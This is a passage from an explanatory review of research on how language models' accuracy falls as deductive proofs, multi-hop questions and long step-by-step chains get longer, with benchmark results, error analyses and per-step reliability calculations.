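*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for several reasoning models on a benchmark of the same name. The benchmark inserts sentences from a large collection of general facts into random arguments. One premise, for example, is that if relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus. When GPT-4 was not shown the premises, it got 33.7% of the verdicts right, almost exactly what guessing among three verdicts would give.

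JustLogic sorts problems by proof size, the total number of arguments in the proof. Proofs of size seven may have several short branches. Their longest chain averages 4.67 steps, and only 2.1% of them are a single seven-step chain.

| Accuracy | Size 1–3 | Size 4–5 | Size 6–7 | Size 8–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 77.3% | 63.3% | 57.3% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 90.0% | 83.3% | 68.0% | 65.0% |

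OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 88.8% overall and 84% at sizes six and seven. Each size has the same number of problems, so its average at sizes one to five works out to about 91%. Its accuracy therefore fell by about 7 points between the smaller and larger sizes, while DeepSeek R1's fell by roughly 19. Eighteen people showed no clear decline, scoring 77.8% at size one and 83.3% at size seven, but each answered only one question per size.

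Newer models are still less accurate on deeper proofs. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tested eight reasoning models on the ProLong benchmark. Its worlds are written in Prolog, a logic programming language, and half of the statements at each depth are provable. All the models were nearly perfect at shallow depths, but most approached chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 until depth 12. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20.

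A proof's depth understates the number of inferences it requires. Most rules have about two conditions, each of which may need its own proof, and every sentence in the rule world is necessary. The median problem length grows from about 350 tokens at depth four to 2,543 at depth ten. The number of inferences probably grows at a similar rate, much faster than the depth.

To separate depth from length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked about statements of different depths in the same worlds. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models:

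| Depth | Accuracy when the world grows with depth | Accuracy when the world's length is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Accuracy fell by 17 points when length was fixed and by 29 when it was not, so both depth and length mattered. Output limits may explain some of the decline, because the Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth ten.

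Many of the models called more statements unprovable as depth increased. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called 97 of the 100 provable statements unprovable. The conjunction model, which must accept every part of a claim to accept the whole, makes the same kind of error. JustLogic shows a similar pattern for OpenAI's o1, which answered "uncertain" on nine of only ten size-seven problems.

The reasoning behind correct verdicts was also often flawed. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 statements unprovable, but its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases.

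ProLong requires little planning because only one rule can establish each kind of statement. GPT-5.5 typically erred by starting correctly and then reporting that a fact was missing when it was in the world. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) covers planning, using proofs in which several paths branch off. With only two or four branches, some models seemed to retain some accuracy however far ahead they had to look, which the paper attributes to guessing. GPT-4o, which had the highest apparent accuracy, wrote fewer than ten tokens on average.

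On some tasks, the decline in accuracy has almost disappeared. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had to fill in hidden parts of formal proofs. Most of the top ten did worse as the proofs got longer, but accuracy fell very gradually for the top four and was essentially flat for Google's Gemini 3.1. Models also had to check finished proofs, which requires no planning because the steps are already given. On that task, accuracy held steady or fell more slowly than it would if models were equally reliable at every step.

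GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 are no longer the strongest models, so it is unclear at what depth the decline now begins.

### Learning the patterns of a generator

A model may do well in artificial worlds because it has learned how a particular program builds them. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) found that BERT could score highly on logic problems sampled the same way as its training data but not on other problems in the same logic. For example, more statements can usually be proved in a world with more rules, so a model could predict the label better than chance just by counting rules. The paper argues that there are countless cues like this, many of them complicated, and that removing them all would be very difficult.

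ProofWriter's worlds also have limited variety. Juran and colleagues found that 85% to 90% of the facts are never used, and that the depth-five questions contain only 42 combinations of required rule types. When Qi and colleagues trained a small Llama model on ProofWriter, the model's PrOntoQA score rose from 79.6% to 92.0%, but its score on ProverQA's easy problems fell from 75.6% to 44.6%. Its score on ProverQA's hard problems rose from 33.6% to 47.2%, however, so the training may also have helped.

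JustLogic has an especially strong shortcut. Its true and false statements repeat or negate a conclusion from the paragraph, while its uncertain statements come from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues wrote a rule that checks whether the statement appears in the paragraph and looks for negation. This rule got 79.6% of the verdicts right without any inference, beating seven of the ten models. On the problems the rule gets wrong, DeepSeek R1 scored 66.2%, compared with 80.9% overall. GPT-5.5's score fell only from 88.8% to 83.2%, so the shortcut can explain little of its success.

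Supporters of artificial worlds reply that researchers can generate new worlds, including deeper ones, whenever they need them. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning* extends PrOntoQA to depth 64 and uses a solver to check every label and depth. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) builds harder RuleTaker worlds from 3SAT, a family of logic puzzles that can be very hard to solve.

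New worlds prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but worlds from the same program may contain the same cues. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train a model to exploit JustLogic's public generator, and that a new test set would not prevent this. Researchers can make the test stricter by changing how they sample the worlds and by checking that no shorter proof exists. Juran and colleagues built 400 problems this way, with an average of 13.3 steps. No possible proof of a problem can skip any of its steps.

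## Why models that know each fact fail to join them

Models make errors on deep proofs even when the prompt contains every fact and rule. They can also fail at the simpler task of combining two ordinary facts. A model may correctly answer that Christopher Nolan directed *Interstellar* and that Nolan was born in London, yet give the wrong answer when asked where the director of *Interstellar* was born.

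Researchers have mostly studied this failure in question answering, but it also affects claim verification. To check the claim that the director of *Interstellar* was born in Canada, a model first has to identify the film's director. ProgramFC writes this step as an explicit question when it splits the claim, whereas a model that judges the whole claim has to identify the director as part of that judgment.

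These experiments score answers rather than true-or-false verdicts, which are easier to get right by luck. By the guessing formula, a model that can work out an unnamed director's birthplace 60% of the time would reach the right verdict 80% of the time, because it would guess correctly in half of the remaining cases.

### The compositionality gap

A model's compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions it gets wrong, out of those whose two parts it answers correctly when asked separately. Press, Zhang and colleagues described the gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023), after testing OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts.

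If models failed only because they lacked facts, the gap would be zero. A gap above zero means per-step reliability, measured on separate questions, overestimates how well a model will do when it must combine the steps.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap again with newer models and four two-step tasks. In one, the model must give the year an author was born from the title of their book. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the author is John Boyne and the answer is 1971. The other tasks were to name the capital of the country where a park lies, translate the opposite of an English word into Spanish, and add 100 to a number and then double the result.

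| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |

Larger Llama models had smaller gaps, but the improvement stopped at 70 billion parameters. The reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, also had smaller gaps than the ordinary models from the same developers. OpenAI has not published enough about o4-mini to show how much of its advantage over GPT-4o comes from writing out steps.

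Some of the measured gap may have other causes. The prompts contained ten examples of inputs and outputs but no question, so a model could fail because it had not inferred the task. Scoring by exact match also penalises some good answers. For "bogus", the expected opposite was "authentic" and the expected answer was its Spanish translation, "auténtico". "Genuino", Spanish for "genuine", would have been marked wrong.

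### Omanic: four parts and one final answer

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 967 four-part questions. The models received no documents and chose each answer from four options. One question starts from the play *Candida*. The model has to identify the play's author (Bernard Shaw) and his country of citizenship (Ireland), work out how many three-person committees a group of seven can form (35), and name the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael).

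Without a chain of thought, models that answered all four parts of a question correctly still got only about 60% of the full questions right. A chain of thought raised that figure by 21.9 points, to about 82%, but made almost no difference when models had missed three of the parts. It seems to help a model combine facts it already knows, but it can't supply missing ones.

The table shows accuracy on each part, with the correct answers to earlier parts supplied, and on the full question:

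| Accuracy | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | 85.6% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.4, chain of thought | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct answer | 89.4% | 87.4% | 86.0% | 66.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chain of thought | 94.4% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 78.4% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct answer | 90.6% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 68.5% | 55.4% |
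| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain of thought | 93.6% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 80.1% | 73.1% |

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. Claude's "direct" answers averaged 611 tokens, compared with 13 for GPT-5.4, so Claude probably wrote out some reasoning in both conditions.

Errors were concentrated in part four, the last part. A chain of thought made errors less common, but they remained concentrated there. Gu and colleagues attribute this pattern to a bottleneck in combining several facts. The models had the correct answers to the earlier parts, so earlier mistakes can't explain the low scores on part four. Without a chain of thought, the average error rate on part four rose only from 28.3% to 33.0% when models had to rely on their own earlier answers.

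Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the final questions themselves. In the *Candida* example, the last part requires subtraction and knowledge of when Irish parties were founded. Accuracy barely changed over the first three parts, which is evidence against a steady decline as facts accumulate.

The scores for the separate parts can also predict the full score. Suppose errors are independent, and a model answers part four correctly at its usual rate if it got the first three parts right, and otherwise guesses among the four options. GPT-5.4 should then score 50.9% without written steps and 70.4% with them. It actually scored 49.2% and 70.8%.

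This close match is misleading. The calculation assumes that a model always answers the full question correctly if it knows all four parts, but models missed about 40% of those questions when they answered without writing out steps. If GPT-5.4 was typical, it must have made up the difference by doing better than chance on questions where it had missed a part, perhaps by ruling out some options. An overall score can therefore match the prediction even when the model often fails to join facts it knows.

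### Overlooking one of the passages

A model that receives documents can also fail because it overlooks one of them. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tested this by placing two needed documents among 16 irrelevant ones. They divided the 18 positions into a beginning, middle and end of six each.

One question from MuSiQue asks which county the racing driver Lloyd Dane was born in. One document says that Dane was a driver from Eldon, Missouri, and another says that Eldon is in Miller County. The first document doesn't say that he was born in Eldon, so someone checking a claim about his birthplace could reasonably answer "not enough information", even though the expected answer to the question is Miller County.

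Accuracy depended on which part of the prompt the two documents were in, but the distance between them within the same part made little difference. Ministral-8B, a small model from 2024, answered 29.7% of MuSiQue questions correctly when both documents were at the beginning and 18.7% when both were in the middle. With one in each place, it scored 21.5%, below the 24.2% average of those two scores. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect, because accuracy falls towards the level of the worst-placed document.

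A similar result could arise if the model identified each document independently, with a probability that depended only on its position. Multiplying those probabilities gives a predicted score of 23.6% for the mixed arrangement. The two-hop result lies between this prediction and that of the weakest-link rule.

The two explanations are easier to tell apart on four-hop questions. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 39.3% when all four documents were at the beginning and 30.6% when all four were in the middle. Moving one document from the beginning to the middle lowered its score to 32.6%, well below the 36.9% that multiplication predicts. But Qwen2.5-14B scored 31.6% in the same mixed arrangement, almost exactly the 31.9% that multiplication predicts. The weakest-link rule therefore describes some models better than others.

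Telling the models which two documents to use raised their MuSiQue scores by 4.8 to 11.5 points when both documents were at the end. This suggests the models could often join the facts once they had noticed them. But the hint also reduced the search from 18 documents to two, which may have made the facts easier to join.

To remove the search altogether, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only the gold evidence. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly:

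| MuSiQue, gold evidence | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 37.4% | 25.8% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.6% | 15.2% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.6% | 37.7% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 42.5% | 34.2% | 42.2% |

All five models did worse at three hops than at two, but four of them did better at four hops than at three. Two of those four matched or beat their two-hop scores, within sampling error. Scores are low partly because the scoring is strict, and more lenient measures would add roughly 8 to 15 points.

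The only reasoning model in the study was Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on. The paper reports that it matched or exceeded its gold-evidence score even with 16 irrelevant documents in the prompt, but an appendix reports that its accuracy on MuSiQue fell when those documents were added. Its accuracy there rose by 2.6 to 5.4 points when it was told where to look, so it must still have overlooked some evidence. On NeoQA, the benchmark of invented news events, it generated about six times as many tokens as it did with reasoning off.

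Misleading hints hurt accuracy on MuSiQue but had little effect on NeoQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a MuSiQue question forms a chain, whereas many NeoQA questions combine facts that a model can find in either order. If so, claims with an unnamed bridge entity should be more vulnerable to misleading hints than claims that list several facts. But NeoQA questions also come with answer options, which may have helped models recover from a misleading hint.

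### Joining facts without written steps

A model that writes out its reasoning can identify Nolan, write down his name, and then use it to look up his birthplace. Without written steps, it has to identify him and find his birthplace internally. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates its representation of every token.

One view is that successive layers resolve successive hops. Early layers would identify Nolan, and later ones would retrieve his birthplace. A model that has learned both facts could still fail if it identifies Nolan too late for the remaining layers to retrieve his birthplace. Earlier experiments support this view. When researchers copied internal states from later layers into earlier ones, the models answered more multi-hop questions correctly.

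Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute this view. They took internal states from two small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, and inserted them into another prompt that led the model to describe what they represented. If the description named a bridge entity or the final answer, the researchers counted that entity as present in the layer the state came from. They compared the first bridge entity, measured at the question's starting subject, with the final answer, measured at the last token of the question. These are averages for questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly:

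| Hops | First layer with the first bridge entity | First layer with the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

At two hops, the bridge entity appears before the final answer, as the layer-by-layer view predicts. At four hops, the final answer appears before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many possible answers from the question as a whole, and that later layers select among them. This would let a model reach a plausible answer without working through the chain.

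Using only correctly answered questions may exaggerate this effect. If a model rarely completes a four-hop chain, lucky early guesses will make up a larger share of its correct four-hop answers. An answer that appears early may also have little influence on the output. When the researchers disrupted early activity at the end of the question, they strongly affected GPT-J, a model from 2021, but affected Llama 3 8B much less.

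Khandelwal and Pavlick found evidence of both routes in a smaller Llama 3 model. When it translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite usually appeared inside the model first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually could not be detected. The route was only weakly related to accuracy, so a final answer isn't necessarily wrong when no intermediate answer is detected.

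The counts that Liu and colleagues published also make it possible to calculate the compositionality gap at each hop count:

| Compositionality gap | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

Llama 3 8B answered 59% of two-hop questions correctly when it knew both facts. It answered 41% of three-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions correctly, compared with the 35% and 21% expected if each additional join succeeded at the two-hop rate. This is consistent with the model reaching some answers without completing the chain, but the four-hop questions may also have been easier to join.

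A model may also have seen a question's subject and answer together in training. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly by associating Johansson with the United States, without knowing her birth year. The researchers excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

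*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter control, in which researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not join two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they sometimes succeeded when one of the facts was real. A model may therefore be able to repeat a fact but still fail to use it when answering a longer question.

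Newer models can do more without written steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. He chose facts that were unlikely to appear together, and kinds of question for which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%:

| Answers without written steps | 2 hops | 3 hops |
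|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

At four hops, every model was at or near chance. A 60% score at two hops implies a per-step reliability of 0.77, so accuracy should be 46% at three hops and 36% at four. Gemini's accuracy fell much faster. The facts differ between hop counts, but the pattern suggests a limit on how many dependent look-ups the model can complete before it has to answer.

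Adding one look-up that depends on an earlier result can greatly reduce accuracy. Gemini answered 89% of questions correctly when it had to add two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, it scored 36%.

Extra tokens with no useful content also helped, probably by giving the model more computation before it answered. The scores for Gemini and Opus come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without those numbers, Gemini scored 46% at two hops and 18% at three.

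Gemini's results are less certain than the other models' because its reasoning mode can't be switched off. Greenblatt had to start the model's reply for it and reject any response that returned reasoning. This unusual format may have lowered Gemini's score, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised it.

### Level scores in chemistry and a collapse in a small model

Reasoning models can show little decline in accuracy as hops increase when they have the evidence and can write out their steps. In *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2025) tested models on 971 chemistry questions with one to four hops, about 245 at each hop count. Language models generated the questions from the introductions to recent papers. One question describes a simple acid made from carbon dioxide, without naming it, and asks which process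 uses it in place of carbon monoxide. To answer, a model has to identify formic acid, then find the passage that links it to carbonylation reactions.

| Correct answers | Without the source texts | With the source texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 44.8% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 45.7% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 68.8% |

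When given the source texts, reasoning models did slightly worse on multi-hop questions than on one-hop ones, but their accuracy stayed nearly level from two hops to four, and they wrote more tokens as the number of hops grew. Turning on reasoning added 4.3 points to Claude's score with the texts but only 0.9 points without them. As with Omanic, writing out steps helped most when the model had the facts it needed.

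The similar scores across hop counts may partly reflect how the benchmark was built. Khodadad and colleagues removed every question that all of their models got wrong. If three- and four-hop questions were removed more often than others, this would have hidden some of the decline. The results without the source texts are also unclear, because the main paper says that one-hop questions no longer had an advantage over multi-hop ones, whereas the appendix says that accuracy fell as hops were added.

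*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026) reports a much steeper fall. Llama 3 8B had to infer a password-like string from invented documents, for example by combining a relative's name with that relative's birth year. Its success rate dropped from 80% at two hops to 0% at four, even though the researchers prompted it to reason step by step.

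The paper describes only 15 multi-hop trials per model, spread over two, three and four hops. If these were split evenly, the model succeeded in four of five trials at two hops and none of five at four. Its overall success rate of 33.3% fits these counts if it succeeded once at three hops. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99% at two hops and as high as 52% at four. An appendix lists 300 trials in total and the main text 120, but the reported standard errors match 15 trials per condition.

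The task also differed from claim verification. The model had up to 50 guesses but no information about how the string combined the facts, so it could find every fact and still fail. On MuSiQue with gold evidence, the score of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 40.5% at two hops to 32.8% at four, with hundreds of questions at each level. This makes a general collapse at four hops unlikely, even for models of this size.

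In the same experiment, a system that used separate copies of Llama 3 8B to extract facts, suggest patterns and produce guesses succeeded in 60% to 100% of trials at each hop count. It could also use its failed guesses to form new hypotheses, so its advantage didn't come only from dividing up the work.

### Finding the cause of a failed check

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the compositionality gap is often a failure of attention rather than reasoning. That could be true when the prompt contains long documents, but a closed-book model has no passages to overlook. If it has to answer immediately, it more likely fails because it can't retrieve one fact in time to use it to find the next.

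Overlooked passages more plausibly explain errors in the open-book setting, where a search may return many irrelevant documents. They should matter less when models are given HoVer's gold evidence, because each claim's evidence comes from at most four articles. Any drop in accuracy there is more likely to come from misreading the claim, writing out too few steps when joining the facts, or wrong labels.

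Researchers could separate these causes by testing several versions of the same claim. They could replace "the director of *Interstellar*" with Nolan's name, point the model to the passage about his birthplace, or let it write out its reasoning. If only the name helps, the model probably failed to identify the director. If pointing to the passage is enough, the model probably missed it. If only writing out the reasoning fixes the error, the model had the facts it needed but couldn't join them internally.

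## Chains of ten steps or more

Most claim verification benchmarks stop at four or five hops. To study longer chains, researchers use artificial tasks in which every step is easy but the answer depends on many of them, such as tracking which side of a coin faces up after 50 steps that may each flip it. In these tasks, as in artificial rule worlds, search failures and wrong labels can't explain a drop in accuracy.

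With per-step reliability *p* and independent errors, a chain of *n* steps stays intact with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to one half gives the length at which success falls to 50%:

n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

At 99% per-step reliability that is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. The table compares these lengths with the accuracy that the guessing model predicts on four-hop claims:

| Per-step reliability | Accuracy at four hops | Steps until success falls to 80% | Steps until success falls to 50% |
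|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.8% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.98% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Once errors are rare, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete chains about ten times as long with the same success rate. On four-hop claims, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than two points to overall accuracy, and a few wrong labels could hide that gain. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore give the illusion that progress is slowing.

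### Fifty coin flips

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, tested small open models on seven tasks that can grow longer without requiring a new skill. In the parity task, a coin starts heads up and a list of people either flip it or leave it alone. The model has to say which side is up at the end. This is one of their ten-step problems:

| Step | Event | Coin afterwards |
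|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matthew doesn't flip | heads |
| 2 | Daniel flips | tails |
| 3 | Carter flips | heads |
| 4 | Carter doesn't flip | heads |
| 5 | Ethan flips | tails |
| 6 | Matthew doesn't flip | tails |
| 7 | Ethan flips | heads |
| 8 | Daniel doesn't flip | heads |
| 9 | Matthew flips | tails |
| 10 | Ethan flips | heads |

A person could also count the flips: there are six, an even number, so the coin ends with the same side up as when it started. The worked examples in the prompts went through the events one at a time, and the models wrote their answers the same way.

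Li and colleagues sorted the mistakes by type. For each task, one or two types accounted for most of the errors. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, on long versions of the tasks:

| Task | Accuracy | Main errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a coin through 50 events | 46.2% | recalling the wrong name | 78.6% |
| Multiply a three-digit number by a six-digit one | 40.0% | using the wrong digit or shifting a result by the wrong number of places | 96.3% |
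| Join the last letters of 10 words | 2.0% | joining the letters wrongly | 52.1% |
| Track the current folder's depth through 30 commands | 53.0% | recalling the wrong command or miscalculating the depth | 56.4% |
| Add and subtract 50 numbers | 41.0% | recalling the wrong operation | 76.3% |
| Count the fruit in 30 sentences | 52.0% | recalling the wrong name | 96.2% |
| Count which of 20 students were doing homework at a given time | 1.5% | recalling the wrong time or misjudging whether a time is in range | 100% |

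In most of the main errors, the model copies the wrong item from the problem rather than miscalculating. The names in the coin problem don't affect the coin, but a wrong name probably means the model has lost its place in the list and may apply the wrong person's action. If accuracy counts only final answers, 46.2% is no better than guessing between heads and tails.

Accuracy fell sharply with length on the coin, multiplication and fruit tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the main error types, because the combined rate of all other errors changed little as problems got longer. But the share of problems containing a given error would rise with length even if its rate per step stayed the same. Some of the other errors, such as misstating the coin's starting position, can happen only once per problem, so their rate is less likely to rise with length.

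Whether per-step reliability itself falls is easier to judge from two tasks that Li and colleagues report at two lengths. The predicted scores below assume that each model's reliability stayed constant:

| Model | 6 words | 10 words, predicted | 10 words, observed | 10 students | 20 students, predicted | 20 students, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 41.1% | 16.9% | 1.5% |
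| Phi-3 | 53.1% | 34.8% | 20.7% | 72.0% | 51.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.0% | 70.4% | 59.0% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On the word task, chance could explain most of the gaps between predicted and observed accuracy if each score comes from about 100 problems. On the homework task, Phi-3's fall from 72% to 1% is far too steep for a constant error rate per step. Each student's times are as easy to check as before, so the longer list itself must have made the steps less reliable.

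Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model of about the same size, solved 98.0% of the 20-student problems and 98.7% of the 50-event coin problems, even without its long reasoning mode. But it got only 24.7% right when multiplying a three-digit number by an eight-digit one. The chain length at which accuracy falls sharply therefore varies greatly between tasks, and it can change a lot from one generation of models to the next.

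### Switching off attention heads

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier parts of the text to the word the model is about to write. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 of them.

The researchers found signals for both the right word and the wrong one at the points where errors typically occurred. Heads in the later layers, which feed information directly into the prediction, carried both signals. Six of the ten most important of these heads were the same for correct and incorrect predictions. The difference was a small set of heads, mostly in earlier layers, that strengthened the wrong signal and suppressed the right one.

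To test this explanation, the researchers switched off individual heads by setting their output to zero. On ten errors in the coin task, switching off any one of four heads raised the average probability of the right word by about 0.6. In larger samples from the coin and multiplication tasks, switching off a single head corrected many errors and left most correct predictions intact.

These interventions are good evidence that the heads contribute to the errors, but weaker evidence about why errors become more common in longer problems. Li and colleagues hypothesize that extra steps intensify the competition between the two signals because the model has more items to search through and has seen fewer problems of that length in training.

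They also built an automatic correction. When the model is unsure of its next word, a small classifier picks three heads that are likely to be causing trouble. The system switches off each head separately and takes a majority vote on the word. For comparison, the researchers ran a version that was told exactly where the errors were:

| Average accuracy on seven tasks | Original | Automatic correction | Correction with error locations supplied |
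|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the automatic correction closed 12% of the gap to a perfect score. Even when given the error locations, it closed only about a third. Llama 3 8B got none of the multiplication problems right with or without help. The heads that Li and colleagues identified may therefore be only part of the cause, or switching off one head at a time may be too crude a repair.

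The method also helped a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek R1. On three of the tasks, its average accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6% and its answers became about 14% shorter. No model in the study had more than 14 billion parameters, so the same heads or competition may not explain errors in much larger models.

### Running totals over thousands of steps

Sinha and colleagues tested larger models on an even simpler task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. The model receives a list of words and must add up their numbers. If "table" is 14 and "grape" is −30, the total after those two words is −16.

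The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the model needs, and the list of words sets the order of the steps. The task therefore requires no planning, a difficulty that caused many of the failures in PrOntoQA's longer proofs. Each step is one look-up and one addition, and the models were much more accurate when they had to do only one of the two operations.

In one experiment, the models received one word at a time and had to reply immediately with the new total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word. But within 15 words, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per word would produce that result, which is well below the model's accuracy on the first word.

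In another experiment, the models received the whole list at once, and the researchers searched for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. When they had to answer directly, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six words. Reasoning models, which could write out the intermediate totals, went much further:

| Model (2025) | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied per-step reliability | Implied half-success length |
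|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 99.99% | about 6,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 99.95% | about 1,300 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 99.94% | about 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 99.81% | about 370 |

The last two columns are calculated from the formula and assume constant reliability, so the half-success lengths are rough extrapolations. A model might run out of space to write, or lose its place more often in a longer list. The models differed little on any one step. GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's, although their implied per-step reliabilities differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. That difference would be almost impossible to measure on four-hop claims.

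Addition is also an easier kind of chain because a model can split the list into groups and add them in any order. A checker, by contrast, has to identify a director before looking up the director's birthplace. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two-by-two matrices, which a model has to multiply in a fixed sequence. No model could multiply even two matrices without written steps, which again helped substantially.

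### Errors that lead to more errors

In the one-word-at-a-time experiment, accuracy on each new word fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just one early mistake carried forward.

Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with prepared ones and varied how many were wrong.

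Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate on the hundredth word than on the first, so length had some effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But when the prepared history contained errors, these large models also became less accurate, and more errors lowered their accuracy further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Language models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

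This breaks the independence assumption behind pⁿ, and it means that a model's accuracy on its first few steps overestimates its accuracy on later ones.

The researchers tried several remedies:

- **Hiding old replies:** showing the model only its most recent turns improved accuracy. This works for a running total, which needs only the last value, but a fact-checker may need an early finding much later.
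- **Asking the model to check itself:** this helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their available space. Qwen3's reasoning models gained almost nothing, because they often made mistakes while checking.
- **Taking a majority vote:** sampling many direct answers helped only slightly, even with as many tokens as a chain of thought would use.
- **Reasoning before each reply:** Qwen3's reasoning models stayed equally accurate on the hundredth word even when every earlier reply was wrong.

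The last result covers only mistakes in earlier replies. The system removed the reasoning behind those replies, and the models worked out each new total without referring back to their old answers. The experiment didn't test the effect of an error earlier in the same chain of thought, which stays in the model's context.

Sinha and colleagues also searched published records of AI agent failures for cases where one mistake seemed to lead to others. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, 33% on an online shopping benchmark and 48% on a benchmark of simulated household tasks. These figures depend on judgements about what caused each failure, so they are much less certain than the results from the addition task.

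### Why a decline can look like a collapse

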